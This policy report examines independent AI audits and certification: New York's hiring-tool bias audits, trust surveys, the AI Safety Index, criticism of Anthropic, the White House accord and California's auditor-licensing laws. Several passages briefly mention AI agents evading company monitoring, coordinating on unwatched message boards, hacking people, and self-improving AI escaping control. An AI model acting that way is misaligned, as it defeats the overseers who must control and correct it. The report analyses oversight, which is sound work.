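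In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe how they read the source code, checked that it calculated the ratio correctly, and fed it malicious data to try to make it produce a biased model. The attacks failed, and pymetrics passed. The university took the whole payment in advance as a grant, kept the right to publish the findings whatever they were, and published its contract.

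Brookings notes that academics with other sources of income did a more thorough audit than a firm that depends on clients. That fits the evidence from Gujarat, but two audits are too few to show much about how money affects auditing.

Wilson and colleagues didn't check whether pymetrics' games identify good employees. With enough candidates, a company that chose among them by tossing a coin would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule too. An employer could therefore rely on this audit for the one claim it tested, but would need other evidence that the software was worth buying.

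The word "audit" had no agreed meaning, so buyers couldn't tell from it how different the two exercises were. Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, told HR Brew (2022) that the field didn't have a common vocabulary.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 defines the term "bias audit". Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

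For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these audits a few months after the law took effect. They searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell whether the employers without a posted audit are breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance by counting for more than any other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this absence of an audit "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply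 to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these audits fell below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market break that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, so this is less inconsistent with the earlier figure than it sounds. The bigger problem was missing data, because in 83% of the audits the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants.

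Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, which is well above 0.8, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it accepted 45 of 150 women, and the ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

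The law allows audits to use test data instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of audit reports did so. At least one auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random number function, so that audit could not show how the tool scores people. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain little or nothing about its own hiring.

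Some vendors and auditors made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor awarded passes even where demographic data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a published review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools,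 and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so employers may face closer checks.

### Why a compulsory audit can reveal so little

If companies had to get audited, outsiders should be able to assume that a company with no published result had a bad one. They can't assume this under New York's law, because each employer can put itself outside the law's scope. As in the situation Dye described, outsiders can't tell a company with bad news from one with no news.

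The law also gives employers a reason not to publish bad results. It sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. But other laws do forbid discrimination, and a published ratio of 0.7 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine for an employer that doesn't publish at $547,500 a year. If an employer with a ratio of 0.7 thinks it has a 1% chance of being fined that much, its expected cost of not publishing is about $5,500. If publishing raises its chance of losing a $2 million lawsuit by even one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000.

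Voluntary audits have the same problem. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find something the company couldn't fix, and the company could then no longer claim ignorance. Companies in New York still face the threat of lawsuits. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but New York State wrote the same kind of claim into its own law that December.

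Gerchick and colleagues propose a central city repository of audits. Even a nationwide version wouldn't fix this by itself, because employers that thought they were exempt would still submit nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law cover every tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however much weight the employer claims to give it. An employer that submitted nothing would then be either not using such a tool or breaking the law, and the city could investigate which.

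### The case for certificates

Defenders of certificates can accept most of this and still argue that certificates raise the minimum standard of practice. Wright and colleagues, who helped expose the weakness of New York's law, think it does some good by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the tools. One company told them that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. That may not have made its hiring fairer, since human recruiters discriminate too and the law doesn't require employers to audit their decisions.

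The argument seems stronger for ISO/IEC 42001. To get certified, a small vendor that has never put anyone in charge of AI risk has to do so, and has to keep records that will help when something goes wrong. Certifiers also find gaps along the way, and NSF sells a baseline audit before the certification audit for this purpose. The standard follows the same pattern as ISO's older ones for quality and information security, according to EVS, the Estonian standards body, so many firms already know how to work with it.

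Certificates also make contracts easier. Without them, each of a vendor's 200 customers might send its own security questionnaire, and few would have the staff to check the answers. With a SOC 2 report, one accounting firm does the checking for all of them. Even a limited check by a competent outsider helps a hospital with a small IT department, which would otherwise have to trust the vendor or not buy at all.

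I think the defenders are right about this, but the better a certificate works as a minimum, the less it helps a buyer choose among the vendors that have it. If all five vendors on the hospital's shortlist have ISO/IEC 42001, the hospital can't use the certificate to tell which chatbot is safest, just as Spence's employer learned nothing from a diploma that everyone had. The hospital can still rule out a sixth vendor without the certificate, although that vendor might just be new or short of money.

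The hospital can get more out of the documents by writing them into the contract. It could require the vendor to keep its SOC 2 report current and to tell the hospital promptly if a certifier suspends its ISO certificate. It should also ask for notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, because the ISO certificate would stay valid through such a change and AIUC's next quarterly tests might be almost three months away. With that notice, the pharmacists could test the new version on their 500 questions before any patient used it.

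## Does independent testing make people trust a company more?

The hospital's pharmacists can test a chatbot themselves, but its patients will at most hear that somebody outside the vendor checked it. Whether that makes them trust the vendor more depends on how one measures trust. People may say they trust a company, or they may act as though they do by using its product or buying its shares. In either case, their trust may be unjustified. Researchers have mostly measured what people say.

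### What people say would reassure them

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out with the University of Melbourne between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with statements beginning "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…". The percentages below include people who only somewhat agreed.

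| Condition | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff to use it responsibly | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| It meets international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
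| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

Three quarters is a large majority, but outside assurance came last, eight points behind the next item. Perhaps people didn't know what "assured" meant or who the third party would be, whereas a right to opt out is easy to picture. Independence also made little difference when respondents were asked who should regulate AI, with 64% agreeing with a dedicated independent regulator and 65% with the industry regulating itself.

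KPMG is an accounting firm, so it could gain from public demand for outside checks. But the university's researchers led the design and analysis, according to the study's American summary, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The low score for third-party assurance is also an unfavorable result for an accounting firm.

A more basic weakness is that the question asks whether people would be more willing to trust a system, not how much more. Someone who becomes slightly less suspicious counts the same as someone who is completely won over. Seven of the eight items also scored between 82% and 86%, which suggests that many people agreed with anything that sounded like a sensible precaution.

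Respondents seem to care about these precautions more than they used to. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share who said such measures would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%. KPMG links this to growing worry about the risks.

A test also can't reassure people who never hear about it, and 83% of respondents didn't know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. If outside tests are as well known as AI laws, 17% of people have heard of one. If 74% of those people become more willing to trust the system, as the survey suggests, that is about one person in eight.

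### Trusting AI and using it

People often use AI without saying they trust it. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that more than half of the people in the same survey were unwilling to trust AI, although 66% used it with some regularity. They may have had no convenient alternative, or used it for things where a mistake didn't matter much.

The survey's correlations show the same pattern. People who thought the current rules on AI were adequate were much more likely to say they trusted AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between thinking the rules were adequate and using AI was weaker, at 0.45.

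Even the first figure doesn't show that better rules create trust. People who already like AI may assume that the rules are fine. The answers also came from one questionnaire, which tends to make attitudes look more closely connected than they are.

So a company could commission excellent tests, improve its survey scores and see little change in sales. Testing could also change what customers do without changing survey scores. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) studies software that invests people's money, and compares how much users say they trust it with how they actually invest. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The researchers ask in their subtitle whether such verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, a company that relied only on surveys would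 wrongly conclude that verification was useless.

### Experiments with labels

Unlike surveys, experiments can show a label to some people and not to others. The results so far conflict. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Scharowski and colleagues found in 2023 that labels raised people's trust in AI, but a study by Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence that they did.

Wischnewski and colleagues explain their result with a "trust tipping point", which researchers describe in two ways. In one version, a label raises trust only in systems that seem less trustworthy than some threshold. In the other, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. Both versions imply that a well-regarded company gains little from a label. Companies want help most when people deeply distrust them, for example because their agents have just hacked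 somebody. If the second version is right, outside testing will do little for their reputation then.

Labels may also need time to build trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes a group of researchers who found that labels didn't increase trust in online shopping, then reported years later that labels were highly effective. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* mentions a 2008 study that found no effect of labels on trust, possibly because participants didn't understand the label or hadn't seen it before. Most people have never seen an AI certificate, so early experiments may understate how much a familiar one could increase trust.

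Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, tested whether the choice between those two words affects how people see the technology. They had 478 people online read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then judge three short scenarios about AI in cars and answer questions about accepting the technology. The wording made no significant difference to how people judged the scenarios, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent, a human quality.

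This result is slightly worrying. Calling a car "trustworthy" doesn't make its controls simpler, so the participants seem to have let a good impression affect their judgment of something the label didn't address. If customers did the same, audit-washing would be easier.

The result on the scenarios is less conclusive. If Dorsch and Deroy split the participants evenly, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also compared one flattering word with another, so the experiment can't show whether either word works better than no label.

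### What a made-up scenario can't show

Studies like this one, which ask people to react to a written description, are cheap and let researchers change one detail at a time. But participants risk nothing by rating an imaginary self-driving car as trustworthy, because they don't have to ride in it. They also usually see one label, whereas a real buyer might see several vendors with similar badges, later read about an accident, and ask a friend.

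The larger problem is that the system described in the study isn't real, so the study can't show whether the extra trust is justified. Suppose a seal makes people follow a chatbot's advice 75 times out of 100 instead of 60. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, fewer than one of those 15 extra decisions will be a mistake on average. If it is right 70% of the time, four or five will be. An experiment that measures only trust would get the same result in both cases.

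A better experiment would use a good and a bad version of a working system, show the seal to only some of the participants using each version, and measure how often participants relied on the system when it was wrong. It would also ask them afterwards what they thought the tester had checked. A patient might wrongly take a certificate for the vendor's management system as evidence that the chatbot's medical advice is accurate, and the vendor's sales figures wouldn't show that misunderstanding.

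Who issues the seal probably matters too. Dorsch and Deroy didn't test this, because their participants read guidelines rather than a named tester's findings. The nearest evidence comes from KPMG, which asked people how confident they were that different organisations would develop and use AI in the public interest. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, 60% in commercial organisations such as banks and retailers, and 78% or more in universities and healthcare institutions. In the United States, at least half lacked confidence in their government.

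Based on those figures, a university's name on a test report might reassure Americans more than a consultancy's or a federal institute's. This is a guess, because running AI well and checking someone else's AI are different jobs. If true, it would be awkward, because the government institutes have far more experience testing unreleased models than most universities.

### How experts grade outside testing

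Expert readers can judge the testing behind a seal instead of relying on the seal itself. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. In the risk assessment area, three of the six indicators concern outsiders: whether experts independently review the company's safety evaluations, whether they get meaningful access before release, and whether the company pays people who report flaws.

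| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it works with a varied set of outside testers, but the reviewers still gave it only a C+. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. If a reviewer weighed all six equally, a company that went from an F to an A on all three outside-testing indicators would gain two points in that area and a third of a point overall, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. By this measure, outside testing can improve a company's reputation among experts, but it can't make up for doing badly on everything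 else.

The reviewers were much less forgiving of silence than ordinary people seem to be. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and all three got an F for risk assessment. Z.ai answered and also got an F, so silence doesn't fully explain the grades. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little.

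For this edition, the institute also asked companies about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to them, and whether the evaluator depended on them commercially. The answers help readers begin to distinguish companies that hire many testers from those that hire independent ones. But the institute can't verify the answers and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The index's scores partly reflect the institute's preferences. Companies score better on one indicator for filling in the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A reader who disagrees with that call has reason to discount the scores a little. The risk assessment grades aren't affected, because they depend on other indicators.

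### Buyers, insurers and investors

Many business customers won't sign a contract for an ordinary product without a certificate from an outside tester, and ElevenLabs got insurance based on one. The evidence that outside testing earns trust is much weaker for frontier models. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that insurance against catastrophic AI risk is hard to develop because insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging the risk. Freedman runs Fathom, and both authors want a market in independent verification, so they had good reason to mention any insurers who already rely on METR's or Apollo's reports. Instead, they describe such a market as something that could emerge.

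Investors are another possible audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that in September, when the heads of both companies were calling for independent testing, experts and analysts told the Associated Press that the companies' cautious talk might also help them with investors before going public. That month a departing Anthropic researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy, which sets out how it will manage risk as its models improve (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

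Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the largest share sale ever. Its embedded evaluators may have reassured some buyers. But people buy shares because they expect them to rise, so even someone who thought Anthropic was reckless had reason to buy if they also thought it was likely to win. The sale is therefore very weak evidence about whether outside testing made anyone trust the company's safety work.

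### "Not a safe AI company"

More than a month after Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, and the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed it by then, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 have signed since.

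The signers disagree about most things in AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It also lists both Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Tegmark's signature is consistent with his institute's index, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier, because the best grade among the nine companies was a C+ and a company can be safer than its rivals without being safe.

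The organisers made three main charges:

- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could escape human control, while presenting its own progress in that direction to investors as an advantage. Its share filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.
- In February it dropped its promise to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures.
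- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

The first charge is well supported. Some of the best evidence is METR's finding, published 13 days before the statement, that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic had given METR's evaluators access, and they reported something its critics could use. A company that invites honest testers can expect this to happen sometimes.

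The second charge is accurate, but the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The signers single out Anthropic because they think it has used its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. The company has a reasonable answer to part of the charge about lobbying. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists the company's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, among choices that had a downside for the company.

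The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* adds that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", which makes researchers afraid to criticise the company. That fear is plausible, but the funding claim looks exaggerated, since METR takes no money from AI companies and some of the field's large donors made their fortunes elsewhere. Readers who believe the funding claim anyway will be less reassured by a favourable report from any safety nonprofit.

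One episode can't show what effect METR's access had, because nobody knows how many people would have signed if Anthropic had admitted no evaluators. The signers are also much more interested in AI than the public is. Still, the charges suggest why the access didn't satisfy them. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian report, points out that the statement criticises the company's conduct and isn't a technical test of its models. A signer can accept a METR finding that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low and still expect the company to build something far riskier next year.

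Outside testing had also played almost no part in an earlier public argument about what Anthropic does when safety costs it money. Nathan Calvin, a critic, listed reasons to distrust the company, including its huge computing deals and a draft bill that would have overridden state laws. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In Mowshowitz's account, the closest either list came to outside testing was Amodei's mention of the company's extensive reports and system cards.

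### Tests that don't bind the company

An evaluator's report can't settle whether to trust a company more unless the company has to act on a bad one. METR said in November that some of Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic doesn't have to accept METR's view, and if it does, it decides what to do about it. In the 2023 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if its competitors carried on. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the version adopted in February contains no commitments at all.

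Suppose Anthropic had instead promised to stop using a model internally if METR found that the model could evade the company's monitoring. A favourable report would be more convincing, because a careless company would take a much bigger risk by making the same promise. But Anthropic could withdraw this promise, as it did its earlier one, so sceptics would want somebody else to enforce it.

There are good arguments against such promises. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, it may fall behind, and Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". A binding promise could also make testing worse. A company that would have to shut down its best model after a bad report has a strong reason to choose a more lenient evaluator, ask a narrower question, or set the threshold so high that nothing crosses it. METR might never have received employee-level access under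 such a promise.

A rule that applied to every developer would deal with the first objection and, if companies couldn't choose their testers, some of the second. Anthropic has proposed a step in this direction with a draft federal bill that would let the US Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* argues that the bill would give up too much state law in exchange for a federal standard that isn't strong enough.

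## What do governments require of the testers and the tested?

The US government does not require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and neither do California or New York. American rules mostly regulate the auditors or require developers to disclose information, and the best-known promise to hire auditors is voluntary. The European Union (EU) asks for more, though partly through a code that developers can decline to sign.

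| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Six companies hire an external auditor by 31 December |
| Federal executive order, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Government vetting of advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Bill in Congress | Government-licensed testers |
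| California SB 53, signed 29 September 2025 | Law | Developers disclose their use of outside assessors |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed 9 September 2026 | Law, with deadlines from 2027 | Rules for auditors, but no duty to be audited |
| California SB 1119, signed 10 September 2026 | Law | Independent child safety audits of companion chatbots |
| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no outside audit |
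| EU AI Act | Law | Developers test their riskiest models, and the European Commission can test them too |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators for most of the riskiest models |

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign.

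Each company agreed to four layers of checks. It runs controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

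This gives the auditor a narrower question than whether the models are safe. Suppose the auditor finds that a company's monitoring reliably flags any agent that contacts an outside website. The auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if nobody is watching the message boards where agents coordinate.

The White House announced the accord's first dates on 3 December, after meeting the companies. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review its compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

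A company must therefore have its auditor in place a month before its standards are due. The auditor could use that month to point out gaps in the drafts, but it would later be auditing the company against standards based partly on its own advice.

The auditors have no deadline, as Stan points out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies therefore choose their own auditors, and none of the four layers requires them to publish the findings. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

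Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote after signing that the accord should give people more confidence that each lab's technology will work as intended. Nobody had yet audited anything under it, so any added confidence rested on the promise alone. The accord will probably change least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have agreements with outside evaluators. It could change more at xAI, which got a D- for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's July index.

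The government can also test models itself. According to Newsday (2026), the June executive order lets officials vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind this confidential process. Without the framework, outsiders don't know what officials tested in a vetted model or what would have counted as failing.

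### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and it could comply with that part by disclosing that none were. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law, according to the Governor of California (2025).

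Even this weak duty helps readers, because a developer that must disclose whether outsiders took part can't use silence to hide information in quite the way Dye described. But "involved" can mean anything from three days of queries to three months on site.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's SB 1119 does now require independent child safety audits for operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support.

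As amended, New York's RAISE Act (S6953-B) closely follows SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they won't have to hire an auditor. A new state office will oversee them.

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate and attack their own general-purpose models if the models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Company staff can do all of this work. But the European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access. This power is the main difference from the American arrangements, under which testers need an invitation from the company.

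The EU's code of practice, which also contains the guideline of 20 business days for testing, describes one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it promise to use qualified, independent outside evaluators in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches could matter a lot while a handful of groups do most of the outside testing. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

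### How a government licenses a tester

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. CNBC reports that Fathom proposed the model in June 2025 and that Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards it. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives, includes IVOs. Fathom helped draft the bill.

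California has already legislated. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Imagine that a small group of hacking specialists wants to become an IVO there. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), this is roughly what would happen:

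1. The state's Government Operations Agency consults working groups and publishes its criteria. They cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest, and freedom from the control of the company under assessment.
2. The group applies, setting out its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The group therefore designs the tests, and the state judges whether it is competent to run them.
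3. A developer hires the group if it wants to. The group can charge market rates, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result.
4. From a year after its designation, the group reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, and on changes in its governance and funding. If it redacts anything, it has to describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years.
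5. The agency can suspend or end the group's status for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on its competence.

The group's annual report doesn't have to include any audit results, so the state could be satisfied with an IVO's methods without learning which companies did badly.

An audit gives the company a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq, finds the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company if it had found the fault that caused the harm and the company hadn't fixed it.

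AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets rules for auditors in general. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California must first register with the state. Registered auditors can't take a client if a business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't evaluate their own earlier work. They can't seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the company a report describing the audit's scope, findings and limits.

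A "covered" audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That leaves out much of the testing that frontier developers now invite. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving and a week of attacks on a chatbot probably wouldn't count. Accenture could probably go on testing how Claude behaves without California officials ruling on its other business with Anthropic.

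Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, moved the deadlines up. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the IVO criteria, instead of 1 January 2028. The law had allowed the registry to open as late as 2029, but the legal analysis in Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for its opening. The December date fits better with Newsom's statement that the order moved oversight of auditors up "by a full year", reported in ANI's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*.

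### Would a licence keep testers honest?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping" to keep their favour. A licence gives evaluators something to lose. If one lenient report keeps a client worth $1 million, and the licence is worth $20 million in future profits, leniency is profitable unless it brings more than a 5% chance of losing the licence.

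So a licence works only if somebody is likely to notice a bad audit. The risk of losing their certificates didn't keep Gujarat's environmental auditors honest, and SB 813 has no equivalent of the surprise backchecks that researchers added there. AB 1405 lets people report misconduct by auditors and protects whistleblowers on the auditors' staff, which should help catch auditors who make up results. It will help less with auditors who interpret ambiguous evidence too generously.

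Licensing could also get more testing done. A government would struggle to hire hundreds of people who understand frontier models, but it could check whether ten private groups employ such people. An IVO could also adopt a new method without waiting for legislators to amend the law. California hasn't been especially quick, though. Even on the accelerated schedule, nobody will know the criteria until spring, and groups can apply only after that.

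The most serious weakness is that developers still choose which IVO to hire. If several groups hold licences, the one known for gentle reports will probably get the most work. SB 813 stops a developer from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring a different IVO the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR takes no money from the companies, so a group that depends on their fees would presumably feel more pressure.

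Companies can also influence the criteria. SB 813 requires the working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, but the engineers have reason to prefer standards their employers already meet.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for a different reason. Its witness told legislators that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors and that a registry without them "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The objection has some force, because a registered auditor must display its registration number on all its advertising for covered audits, and a customer could easily mistake the number for the state's endorsement of the auditor's skill.

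Concern about liability has already changed the law. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies civil immunity for harm from a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a milder provision, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either provision would have made a lenient pass very valuable to a company, and people harmed by the model would have borne the losses from the auditor's mistake. The final wording lets the court decide how much weight to give the audit.

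### Why Anthropic and OpenAI backed the laws

Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, but that California could help set the rules until there was one. He also told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that OpenAI supports the act's IVO provision. But TechCA, a trade association, opposed AB 1405, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

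The two developers gave up little by supporting these laws, because SB 813 expressly doesn't require anyone to get an audit. Both companies already use outside evaluators. If those evaluators become IVOs, the companies could get some protection in court for that work. A state licence could also make a favourable report more believable, which the companies can't do by praising their own evaluators.

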